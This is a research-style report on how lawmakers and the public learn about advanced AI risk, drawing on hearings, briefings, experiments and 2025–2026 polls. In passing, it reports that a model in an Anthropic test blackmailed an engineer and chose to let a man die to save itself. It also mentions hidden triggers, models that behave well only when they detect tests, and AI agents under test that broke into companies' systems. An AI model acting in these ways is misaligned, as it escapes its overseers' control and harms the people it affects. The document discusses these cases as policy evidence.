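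Staff have the most day-to-day influence on what members of Congress learn about advanced AI, because they choose what members read and whom they meet. A typical aide handles several subjects without specializing in any of them. Congress had its own specialists in the Office of Technology Assessment until it closed the office in 1995, and members have relied more on outsiders since.

Many of these outsiders come from think tanks. Of the four witnesses listed for an April 2025 House hearing on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, three came from think tanks and one from a university (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025, *Transcript*). All three witnesses at a later hearing on Chinese theft of American AI worked for think tanks, according to *Transcript of Representative André Carson’s Opening Statement*. People from think tanks can explain a technical subject quickly and usually have a proposal ready, which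 is what Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs need when a policy window opens.

Lawmakers also learn from one another. The political scientist Adam Zelizer briefed about 75 members of a Southern state legislature on real bills, choosing at random which members heard about which bills. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information* (Zelizer, 2018) observed that theories of lobbying assume information changes lawmakers' positions, although there was little direct evidence for this. According to the Niskanen Center, a think tank that interviewed Zelizer, lawmakers take cues from their best-informed colleagues and change their minds when those colleagues do. If this holds for AI, campaigners might achieve more by teaching one respected member thoroughly than by sending leaflets to fifty. But Zelizer's bills dealt with ordinary state business. On AI, members may have no well-informed colleague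 to follow, or may follow one who is confident but wrong.

Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* describes a private chat in which nine Democratic state legislators compare what lobbyists have told them. Alex Bores of the New York State Assembly, who founded the chat, said the lobbyists were going from state to state and "sometimes saying different things to different people". While he was working on New York's AI safety law, others in the chat were thinking ahead, about lobbyists rather than AI, and worried that a weak section on outside audits would become the most that any state could demand. Partly for that reason, he and his co-sponsor saved the section for another bill.

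### After ChatGPT

In May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, YouGov surveyed more than 100 British MPs for Appraise, a network of people who work in AI policy and advocacy. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that 44 per cent felt optimistic about AI, but only 23 per cent felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. The government had just left the regulation of AI to existing regulators. Carter's *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI* reports that only 6 per cent of MPs thought those regulators had the skills for it. Conservative MPs were about as doubtful of their own government's plan as Labour MPs were.

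That autumn, Senate leaders in Washington held nine closed meetings called AI Insight Forums. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman attended the first, along with union and civil rights leaders. On 1 and 2 November, the British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm.

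The United States and China both signed the Bletchley declaration, which officially acknowledged the danger of advanced AI. This fell short of a shared understanding, because governments could sign without agreeing on how a catastrophe would happen or what they should give up to prevent one. The summit did have lasting practical results. Britain founded the institute that now tests models for the government, and governments at the summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report. But the political mood had changed by the time of Vance's Paris speech in February 2025, and that year Britain and the United States both removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names.

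The best record of how American officials' opinions changed in 2023 comes from local government. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares a survey of 524 local officials in 2022 with another of 504 in 2023. Democrats supported regulating AI more strongly than Republicans in both years, but Republican support grew to a majority in 2023. A little over half of officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. The two surveys sampled different people, so they cannot show whether any individual changed their mind, and events other than ChatGPT's release could also explain the shift. The researchers knew of only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI, which was mostly about whether to adopt technologies such as self-driving cars and robotic surgery.

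People who work on national security seem to expect more from AI than local officials do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most respondents expected systems like AGI within a few years and superintelligence soon after. That is decades earlier than the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted, although the panel used a demanding definition.

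### An experiment with 7,300 emails

In late 2021, two political scientists at Purdue University tested what gets lawmakers' attention (Schiff and Schiff 2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*). They worked with an AI think tank to email the offices of nearly every state legislator in the United States, more than 7,300 in all, and randomly assigned each office one of six messages.

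Two of the messages told stories, one about growing competition between the United States and China and the other about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after facial recognition software misidentified him. Two more gave neutral facts about AI and included a fact sheet. The last two, for comparison, only described the think tank and linked to its website. Within each pair, one message stressed technological and economic competition and the other stressed ethics and social effects. All six invited the legislator to a webinar that December.

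Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by whether anyone in the office clicked on a link, registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the plain description, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories raised it by 34 per cent, a difference small enough that the researchers treat the two as equally effective. Offices in both parties were as interested in ethics as in competition. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions responded more, and so did states that had not yet passed laws on AI. Schiff and Schiff later pointed out that advocates face a dilemma, since the legislatures with the least information are also the hardest to reach.

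Clicking a link does not show that anyone understood the material. An aide may have opened the page and closed it again, or forwarded it to a member who never read it. A legislator who opened the story about China might have learned only that there was a race. Nobody tested what people had learned at the webinar. The percentages are also relative. If five offices in a hundred had responded to the plain email, a 34 per cent increase would bring the number to fewer than seven. The plain email linked only to an organisation's website, so part of the increase may have come from giving people a more interesting link.

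A message can also get lawmakers' attention without winning their support. *When Tried and True Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (2021), a study of messages to state legislators about public spending on childcare, found that stories could weaken support for the policy they were meant to promote. A vivid story may remind sceptical readers of what they dislike about the proposal.

### How AI becomes a party issue

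The Purdue researchers followed up their emails with a questionnaire to 7,355 state legislators. Only 129 offices replied, or about 2 per cent, and Republicans were somewhat over-represented. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) combines the answers with the history of four AI measures in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado.

Legislators in both parties agreed on general aims but disagreed about how to achieve them. Sixty-five per cent thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no clear difference between the parties, and 96 per cent favoured managing AI carefully, though few people would oppose that. Two-thirds of Democrats wanted formal regulation, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans. On autonomous weapons, 65 per cent of Democrats but only 29 per cent of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits. Republicans also ranked private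 companies much higher than Democrats did as a group worth listening to. On security and competition, both parties ranked academics third on average.

State bills show the same pattern. In 2019 an Idaho bill would have required proof that software for deciding who stays in jail before trial was free from bias. Opponents denied that the software was biased, so the bill's Republican sponsor switched from talking about race to talking about secrecy, asking how anyone could judge a "black box". The amended bill passed unanimously. In Colorado in 2021, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported limits on insurers' use of AI, while ten insurance associations opposed them or wanted large exemptions. No academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. In 2022 six academics spoke for a Colorado bill restricting facial recognition, which won some Republican votes. It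 also helped that the police and other users of the technology were divided.

Jacobson and colleagues suggest that leaving a problem vague may help to get a first law passed. If legislators agree most easily before anyone has said exactly what the danger is, a united legislature may be aware of the problem but understand little about it. A split may mean that members have understood enough to see what they would have to give up, or that they have stopped thinking about the problem and begun following their party. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize* (2025) reports that state legislators take some of their priorities from national politicians. A quarrel in Washington can therefore spread to states that had been working on the subject without much conflict.

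None of the four measures concerned catastrophic risk, and the legislators answered the questionnaire before ChatGPT existed. In 2025, members of both parties in Congress brought up loss of control over AI.

### The hearing of 25 June 2025

The House Select Committee on China's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025) is the transcript of a hearing that lasted an hour and forty minutes. The committee had advertised the hearing as being about the "AI arms race" in *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025). The witnesses were Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist; Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

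Beall told the committee that the United States was in two races, one with China for commercial and military advantage and another towards superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time". He suggested that if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, the American and Chinese governments should hold a narrow dialogue about limits, provided they could find ways to verify those limits. Clark said that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" could arrive by late 2026 or early 2027, and that winning the race would not be enough if the technology was unsafe.

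Fourteen members asked questions. Half of them asked about something that bears on strategic understanding.

| Member | What the member asked | What the question shows |
|---|---|---|
| Raja Krishnamoorthi, Democrat | Whether a model in an Anthropic experiment had chosen to let a man die to save itself | Factual knowledge of one experiment |
| Neal Dunn, Republican | Whether a Chinese model could behave well for six months and then change | Factual knowledge, and a sound doubt about testing |
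| Dusty Johnson, Republican | Whether putting safety first would slow the country down | A real trade-off, but only from the American side |
| Ritchie Torres, Democrat | Whether the Manhattan Project was a good comparison or a false one | Interest in the balance of power, nothing about control |
| Seth Moulton, Democrat | What an international agreement on AI should forbid, and how to begin | A grasp that domestic rules are not enough |
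| Nathaniel Moran, Republican | How to use AI that does its own research, and where to draw a red line for China | Knowledge of how control might be lost, applied mainly to the rival |
| Jill Tokuda, Democrat | Whether any country, including the United States, might lose control of an AI that everyone would then have to face | Strategic understanding of rivals and control together |

Tokuda asked the best question because she did not assume that the winner would be safe. If a Chinese accident could harm Americans however careful American companies were, the United States would have a reason to want Chinese AI to be safe as well as behind. She did not draw that conclusion herself. Her five minutes were nearly over, so she asked the witnesses to reply in writing, and nobody discussed the question in the room.

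Several other lawmakers touched on the danger of losing control of AI, then returned to the race with China. Krishnamoorthi showed a clip from *The Matrix* in which humans fight machines that have escaped their control, then warned that China wanted to dominate AGI and would use it for surveillance. These are different risks, since a machine that nobody controls would not be under Beijing's control either. When Moran asked where the red line was, Beall put it at the point where an AI can build its own successors. Moran agreed, and closed by repeating that the United States had to win. He did not ask what should happen if an American company reached the line first, although Clark had just told him that this kind of research carried risks for American developers too.

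The follow-up questions are more encouraging. Dunn had read about a test in which Claude tried to blackmail an engineer, and Clark told him not to worry, because companies did such research and published it. Dunn then asked about models that hide their behaviour. He learned that finding a hidden trigger might take an Anthropic team a month, and said he was not sure he felt much better. When Clark said that safety and speed did not conflict, Johnson replied that he wanted to believe it. He then asked Mahnken, who answered that too much emphasis on safety would "absolutely" slow the country down.

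But members did not question some large claims. Mahnken said he suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about risk, and no one asked for his evidence. No one followed up on Beall's condition by asking how either country could verify a limit on superintelligence. Moulton, who wanted an agreement like the Geneva Conventions, told the witnesses that Americans were already following good norms on their own.

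Commentators took quite different views of the hearing. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* said the members seemed "to actually understand the technology", and that such questions would have been unthinkable a few months earlier. *Congress Asks Better Questions* described most of the discussion as rehearsed talk of democracy against authoritarianism, with some excellent questions. The transcript supports the second view better. But it covers only one morning of one House committee focused on China, and nobody outside the members' offices knows which questions staff wrote.

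### Britain, Europe and elsewhere

In Britain, the fullest evidence comes from *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026), a report by ControlAI, a non-profit campaign group that warns of human extinction from superintelligence. The group began briefing parliamentarians in September 2024 and asked them to sign a statement. Of the first 140 briefings, 126 were with the politicians themselves and 14 with staff alone, which is unusual access. Just over a third were with members of the House of Lords. By February 2026, more than 100 lawmakers in London, Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast had given their support.

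ControlAI treats a public stance as a verifiable signal that a politician understands the issue. A signature does show that a politician is willing to be associated with the claim, which has some value because lawmakers may speak more freely once they see that colleagues have done so. But people can sign a statement they don't fully understand after a short, persuasive meeting with someone they like, and ControlAI did not test what its signatories could explain. Because it briefed politicians to win their support, it would also count one who understood the argument and rejected it as a failure.

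Eleven of the supporters, MPs from three parties, went further and sponsored an amendment that would have made the government report on the possible causes of AI emergencies, including superintelligence (*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*). Members of the House of Lords have also questioned ministers. According to Hansard, Parliament's official record, the government said on 26 January that people still disagreed about what superintelligence was and whether anyone could achieve it (*Superintelligent AI*, 2026). When Baroness Berger asked again eight days later, Lord Leong replied for the government that some experts expected AI to exceed human abilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security (Hansard, 2026). Both answers referred to the AI Security Institute, a public body that ministers could consult.

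The European Union's actions on AI are well documented, but there is very little evidence of how well its lawmakers understand the subject. The AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable models to assess large-scale risks, and the accompanying code of practice lists loss of control among them. Some of the people involved therefore understood the subject well enough to write about it, but that does not show how many of the roughly 700 members of the European Parliament did. Researchers do not seem to have published an experiment like Schiff and Schiff's on them, or repeated surveys of legislators in India, Japan or Brazil. Most of the evidence on how lawmakers learn about AI concerns Americans, and much of it concerns state and local politicians, who will not take part in negotiations with countries such as China.

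### In whose interest?

Critics say AI companies teach officials to see AI as the companies would like. Companies know things about their models that nobody else does, and they readily make time for officials. At the hearing, Krishnamoorthi referred to something Anthropic's Clark had told members at an earlier meeting, and Dunn had read about the blackmail test in Clark's newsletter. Clark recommended stricter controls on chip exports to China, much more electricity for AI, faster adoption of AI by the government and more federal testing. When Ro Khanna asked whether some outside checks should be compulsory, Clark said it was too early to decide. Most of this advice would have helped Anthropic, though all of it may also have been good.

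Other companies spent money on the opposite side of some of these questions. That same week, Transformer reported that the American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, was spending at least $1 million on advertising to support a ten-year ban on state AI laws. In Europe, an industry association was calling for a pause in applying the AI Act. British ministers were also meeting often with AI executives, and the technology secretary had recently met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

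People who fear an AI catastrophe face a similar charge. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, one of the donors behind RAND's exercises, was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. At the 2025 hearing Ashley Hinson, a Republican, asked Clark about Anthropic staff who had held influential roles at Open Philanthropy and in the Biden administration. He replied that the company's goal was to win the race and make reliable technology, which did not really answer her question. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI had drafted, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

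Each camp also accuses the other. ControlAI's head, Andrea Miotti, says in California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* that companies are lobbying hard to slow public awareness of the danger. He offers no evidence in the article, and he has an obvious interest in making this claim.

The defenders' best reply is that access to lawmakers does not guarantee control over their decisions. Days after the advertising campaign for the ban on state laws, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. More than 100 British lawmakers signed ControlAI's statement, but the government still answered questions about superintelligence very cautiously. When lobbyists contradict one another, lawmakers can also compare their claims, as Bores and his colleagues do.

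Self-interested people can also be right. The trade association for bail insurers helped write Idaho's 2019 law because the software threatened its members' business, but the public can now inspect how that software works. Anthropic's blackmail test was evidence against its own product. A lawmaker can ask whether someone else has checked a fact, no matter who supplied it, and some advocates now encourage this. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a May 2026 booklet for policymakers, describes three views of AI: hype, a normal technology, and a path to superintelligence. It advises officials to ask anyone with a proposal what evidence would change their mind, and whether that evidence will arrive before it is too late to act on it.

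The record shows that interested parties supply most of what lawmakers hear about advanced AI. There is much less evidence that they determine what lawmakers believe, partly because hardly anyone has measured those beliefs before and after a briefing. More seriously, lawmakers cannot check most of what they hear. An aide with a week to prepare can find out who pays a witness, but does not have a month to test a model for hidden behaviour. Government testing bodies can do such work and have no product to sell but, as Khanna pointed out to Clark, companies in the United States did not have to submit their models for testing.

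## How does the public form its view of advanced AI risk?

Lawmakers also listen to voters, and they learn what voters think of AI mainly from opinion polls. Pollsters asked Americans about AI in at least six national polls in September and October 2026, after AI agents in a test had broken into another company's systems. Such polls measure four things that headlines often conflate. Concern is how worried people are, and knowledge is whether they know what AI does and how it might cause harm. Salience is how much AI affects their vote compared with other issues. Support for a rule is whether they would back it, ideally after hearing its downsides. A voter can be very worried about AI, know little about it, favour a strict safety law and still choose a candidate because of grocery prices.

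### Concern since 2021

Few pollsters have asked the same question about AI over a long period. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed surveys, mostly from the United States and Britain, in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* They listed the lack of high-quality tracking studies among the main gaps in the research, and warned that survey results depend heavily on wording, sampling and timing.

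The best long series comes from the Pew Research Center, which has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 37 per cent were more concerned than excited in 2021 and 52 per cent in June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults. Pew had already recorded 52 per cent in the summer of 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release, and the national figure has hardly moved since. Daily Kos' *Where do people fit into an AI future?* (2025), a partisan column about polls, gives Pew's 2025 figure as 50 per cent. Concern kept climbing among adults under 30, though, and 55 per cent of them are now more concerned than excited.

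Other questions show a later rise. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that 55 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac University in March 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 63 per cent of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up 7 points in two years. These results are consistent with Pew's, because someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 can become much more worried without changing their answer to Pew's question.

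People worried much less about AI before chatbots. In 2018 the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans about 15 global risks. *Additional data analysis results*, an appendix to their report, shows that respondents on average put the chance of harm from AI at 45 per cent, level with synthetic biology and below the other 13 risks, which included food crises and global recession.

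There is less evidence from outside the United States. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute have asked people what would make them more comfortable with AI. The share who chose laws and regulation rose from 62 per cent in their first survey, in late 2022, to 72 per cent two years later. Dreksler and colleagues found that people in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than people in Britain or the United States. People there also trust their governments more to regulate it. A 2023 KPMG study of 17 countries, cited in Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), found that 86 per cent of people in China and 70 per cent in India had confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 49 per cent in the United States and 45 per cent in Britain. Chinese respondents may feel less free to criticise the government to a stranger, so part of that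 gap may not be real.

### Before and after the summer of 2026

Two pollsters asked Americans the same question before and after September's public arguments about slowing AI down, and neither found a clear change.

In late September, Quinnipiac repeated its question about harm in daily life. This time 53 per cent expected more harm than good, according to *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*, a summary by the Lebanese outlet Al-Ahed News. That is 2 points lower than in March. Each poll had a margin of error of about 3.5 points, and the margin for the difference is nearly 5, so concern may have risen slightly, fallen slightly or stayed the same.

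The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39 per cent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September thought AI was having a negative impact on society. That was up from 36 per cent in August and the highest share since the pollsters first asked in March. But the 3-point rise could be due to chance, and some of the August respondents may already have heard about the attack.

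The two polls that asked about the speed of AI development are also not directly comparable. In February 2026, 63 per cent of the 5,119 adults in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) said AI was advancing too quickly. In October, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported a figure of 64 per cent from a new AP-NORC poll. But 16 per cent of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while the three answers in the AP-NORC poll (too fast, about right and too slow) account for practically everyone. Excluding the unsure respondents raises Pew's figure to 75 per cent. We therefore cannot tell from these polls whether opinion changed between them, or in which direction.

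Some 69 per cent of Americans told Reuters and Ipsos that they had followed reports of AI companies calling for a slowdown. The figures may have stayed flat because most people who were going to worry already did. Alternatively, the repeated questions may be about the wrong thing. An attack by AI agents on a technology company does little harm to anyone's day-to-day life, so a person could reasonably become more afraid of losing control of AI and still give Quinnipiac the same answer as in March. To measure that change, pollsters would have needed to ask about loss of control in the same words before and after the summer.

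### How many Americans expect extinction?

Within a month, pollsters produced figures for public fear of extinction that ranged from 17 to 73 per cent.

In mid-September, Public First asked 2,064 adults for Politico how great the risk was that AI would destroy humanity. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported that more than half of Americans believe AI could wipe out humanity. That majority combines the 17 per cent who thought AI would almost certainly do so, the 20 per cent who saw a significant risk and the 26 per cent who saw a moderate one. On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 per cent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. In October, ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos asked 2,545 adults about several dangers, and 33 per cent saw a high risk of extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most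 Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, a reprint of ABC's report.

| Poll | Strong answers | Including milder answers |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, 13–15 September | 37% see a significant risk or near certainty | 63% with "moderate" risk |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 38% very concerned | 73% with "somewhat" concerned |
| ABC, *Post* and Ipsos, 9–13 October | 33% see a high risk | Not reported |

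In each poll, between 33 and 38 per cent of Americans gave a strong answer. The headline figures vary much more, mostly because some include milder answers and others don't. The strong answers also don't all mean the same thing. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred may be very concerned about it, as most people would be about a one in a hundred chance of dying on their next flight, but would probably not call the risk high.

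The figures are higher still when pollsters ask what *could* happen. In July 2023, 86 per cent of voters told YouGov that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event. Anyone who thinks such an event is possible, however unlikely, should answer yes. According to Axios, the group behind the poll, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, favours a cautious approach to AI.

### Support for slowing down

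Most Americans want government to regulate AI more, and this holds across differently worded questions. Two-thirds of respondents, and 54 per cent of Republicans, told ABC's pollsters that the federal government was doing too little. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. This question is better worded than most because it mentions a drawback.

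Public support for slowing or stopping AI falls as the proposed measure gets stronger. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 per cent of Americans said slowing AI down would be a good thing and 13 per cent said it would be a bad thing. When Public First asked about a pause that same month, 48 per cent were in favour and 31 per cent wanted development to continue. Hardly anyone in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll of 2,051 adults, wanted to stop AI completely.

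Americans are also unsure whom to trust to oversee AI. In the Fox News poll, 28 per cent of voters wanted the technology industry to do it, 26 per cent the states and 24 per cent Congress. About half of ABC's respondents trusted neither party on the subject. Since 86 per cent of voters want safety standards, a legislator can conclude that few would object to them in principle, but most of those voters have not said who should write the standards or what they should contain.

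Commentators do not always quote such figures accurately. After the election Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said without naming a source that 67 per cent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. Pew's February survey found 63 and 2 per cent, and AP-NORC's, which came later, found 64 and 8 per cent. Wiblin also said that four in five Americans, including almost 80 per cent of Republicans, wanted to keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development. Gallup found nearly the same in the spring of 2025, with 80 per cent overall and 79 per cent of Republicans, in a survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. If that is his source, the figure was about a year and a half old and can't show how the incidents affected opinion. His errors are small and don't change his argument, since most Americans do think AI is moving too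 fast.

### AI in the November 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Wiblin judged that AI was "maybe the fourth or fifth most significant driver" of the vote against Republicans. Exit polls offer some support for this, but the evidence is mostly about data centres, not AI in general.

More than half of voters called data centres a major factor in their vote, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). But voters could name as many major factors as they liked, and about nine in ten named each of the cost of living and government corruption, according to CBS News' overview of the exit poll (2026). When voters had to choose a single issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. A separate CBS News analysis (2026) of how Democrats won discusses prices, tariffs, immigration and the war with Iran,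 but not AI.

Other networks' exit polls can't confirm these results independently. Asianet Newsable's *Voters Send Sharp Warning As Economic Anxiety Shapes Outcomes* (2026) reports that one firm, SSRS, conducted the exit polls for a group of major news organisations.

The reasons people gave for opposing data centres had little to do with catastrophe. In August, survey researchers asked 1,000 adults to explain their opposition in their own words, and described the answers in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). About 28 per cent mentioned environmental damage, 15 per cent noise and other effects on their quality of life, and 10 per cent utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed general distrust of AI or the companies that make it, and some of them may have been thinking of jobs or privacy rather than catastrophe.

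The researchers found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. That doesn't prove that data centres changed anyone's vote. Some people may have turned against Trump because of prices and then against data centres because he supported them. Ballot measures are better evidence that the issue matters to voters, who approved 40 of 41 measures limiting data centre construction, including a complete ban in Ohio. The public can therefore restrain AI companies for reasons unrelated to loss of control.

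### Learning from experience and imagination

Psychologists have found that people can make quite different choices about a risk depending on whether they learn about it from experience or from other people's descriptions. A person who lives near a data centre can hear it, but nobody has experienced a loss of control over superintelligence, so people know about that risk only from descriptions.

In 2004 Ralph Hertwig and colleagues offered students several gambles, including a choice between a small certain loss and a one in ten chance of a much larger one. Some students read the odds, while others had to learn them by pressing buttons to draw sample outcomes. About two-thirds of those who read the odds chose the small certain loss, compared with fewer than a third of those who sampled. The students who sampled typically drew only about seven outcomes from each option. There is nearly an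 even chance that a one in ten outcome won't appear in seven draws, so many of these students never saw the large loss.

People who live with a rare danger usually see nothing go wrong, so they learn from experience to ignore it. When the disaster does happen, they may overreact for a while and then forget. The economist Justin Gallagher found this pattern in American flood insurance. More people bought it the year after a flood, but over the following decade the number fell back to its earlier level.

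Dirk Wulff and colleagues combined dozens of such experiments in 2018 and found a reliable difference between learning from description and learning from experience, although its size varied with the gamble. But the stakes were small, the sampled outcomes came within minutes, and none of the experiments involved AI.

There is some evidence that using AI makes people less afraid of it. BetaNews' *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't* (2025) reports a Gallup survey in which 49 per cent of Americans saw AI as another technology that people would learn to use, and 49 per cent saw it as very different and a threat to society. Among daily users of generative AI (systems that write text or make images), 71 per cent saw it as another technology to learn, compared with 35 per cent of people who never used it. But people who already feared AI may have avoided it, which would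 produce the same gap. Trends over time also give reason to doubt that use simply reduces fear. According to Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 33 per cent in 2024 to 49 per cent in 2026, while concern did not fall. Young adults use chatbots more than older people do and have become more worried.

People also judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples or picture it, a habit that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the availability heuristic in 1973. A few years later, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked Americans how often various causes killed people. Accidents make the news more than most deaths from disease, and respondents judged that accidents killed about as many people as diseases did. Diseases actually killed about 15 times as many.

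In a 1985 experiment that may be more relevant to AI, Steven Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine catching a fictional disease. Students who imagined familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, thought they were more likely to catch it than those who tried to imagine vague ones, such as an inflamed liver, because the vague symptoms were harder to picture. Similarly, a model that behaves well in tests because it can detect them is harder to picture than a killer robot. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press about its poll, brought up *The Terminator* and said that people relate to it.

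If people judge AI risks by how easily examples come to mind (the availability heuristic), films may have led them to overestimate the chance of extinction and hardly notice less cinematic ways of losing control of AI. ABC's results fit this only in part. They show that 73 per cent of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, more than twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction. Hacking had been in the news, but it is also far more likely than extinction, so respondents may have been reasoning well.

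### What warnings do to people

Experiments on metaphors and frames have found that messages about AI have small effects, but those experiments mostly measured general support for AI. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich asked whether warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI is already doing. That question matters more to the dispute between people who fear a future catastrophe and people who want governments to deal with present harm.

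Three preregistered experiments, published in 2025, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from the harms AI already causes. (Preregistration means researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, so they can't choose whichever result looks best afterwards.) The 10,800 participants, from the United States and Britain, read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its present effects on society, or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about bias, misinformation and other present harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants worried much more about present harms than about extinction.

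These experiments are good evidence against the idea that a person has a fixed amount of worry to divide between dangers. They don't settle the argument about distraction, because they tested only members of the public, and Gebru, Bender and others also worry about distracting lawmakers. Reading a few headlines may also have a different effect from hearing about extinction for years.

Frightening messages usually have some effect in other fields. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 studies in 2015, mostly on health, and found that fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by a little under a third of a standard deviation on average. Fear appeals worked better when they also told people what they could do. A warning about smoking can include advice to quit, but there is no obvious equivalent advice to give a private citizen about superintelligence. Theusch told the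 Associated Press that he had no way to control what AI would become. Campaigners can tell people to write to their representatives, though this protects them much less than quitting smoking would.

### What the public understands

Americans worry about AI, but many do not know how it works. When the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, asked in 2025 what ChatGPT does when it is asked a question, 45 per cent said that it looks up the answer in a database, and only a little over a quarter knew that it predicts which words should come next. This mistake matters for judging risk because if a chatbot only retrieved answers from a database, its makers could inspect the database and remove dangerous answers. It would also be hard to see how such a system could learn a goal nobody intended.

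Some poll answers are also hard to reconcile. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025) reports an October 2025 YouGov poll in which 61 per cent of Americans thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63 per cent thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could not control it. At least 24 per cent must therefore have said both. They may have meant that each was somewhat possible, or that AI could escape human control without being more intelligent than people, but some had probably never compared the two ideas.

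The same problem appears in views on rivalry. Most Americans in the September CBS News poll wanted to slow AI down, and most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. Both would be possible if China slowed down too, or if the American lead were large enough, but the published results do not show which of these respondents had in mind. When other polls made people choose, most chose safety. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent thought it more important to develop AI safely and 23 per cent to stay ahead of other countries. In the December Fox News poll, voters had preferred careful development to rapid advancement by four to one. Neither question covered what China would do if America were careful.

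Zhang and Dafoe came closer to testing strategic understanding in 2018. They asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work hard with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race. The answers were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05, where −1 would mean complete opposition and 0 no relationship. Among respondents who had just read about the risks of an arms race, the correlation was −0.12. People who saw the two policies as competing would have tended to favour one and reject the other. Agreeing with both can be sensible, since a government may want to negotiate from strength, as Reagan did. But if many people had thought about how Chinese officials would interpret an American military build-up, the two answers would probably have been more closely related.

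The American public is aware of the danger and wants it controlled, and many people understand that companies in a race may neglect safety. There is very little evidence that most people understand how a rival would respond to restraint or how anyone could check compliance with an agreement, partly because pollsters almost never ask. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she did not accept the argument that drives the race with China, "they're doing it, so we have to do it." A standard poll question could record her opinion, but not what she expected China to do next.

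## Have real AI incidents changed what lawmakers understand?

Legislators leave a fuller record of their views than poll respondents do, through letters, draft bills and repeated television statements. We can therefore compare some of their statements from before and after the summer of 2026, when AI agents under test broke into other companies' computers. The break-ins, and the company insiders who spoke out afterwards, clearly raised attention in Congress and led to more detailed proposals. But by early December Congress had passed no law governing advanced AI models, and there was little sign that members understood rivals or verification much better than before.

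| Step in 2026 | Attention | What lawmakers said | Proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview and a House roundtable, April | Moderate | Many different fears, few of them specific | A package of earlier bills |
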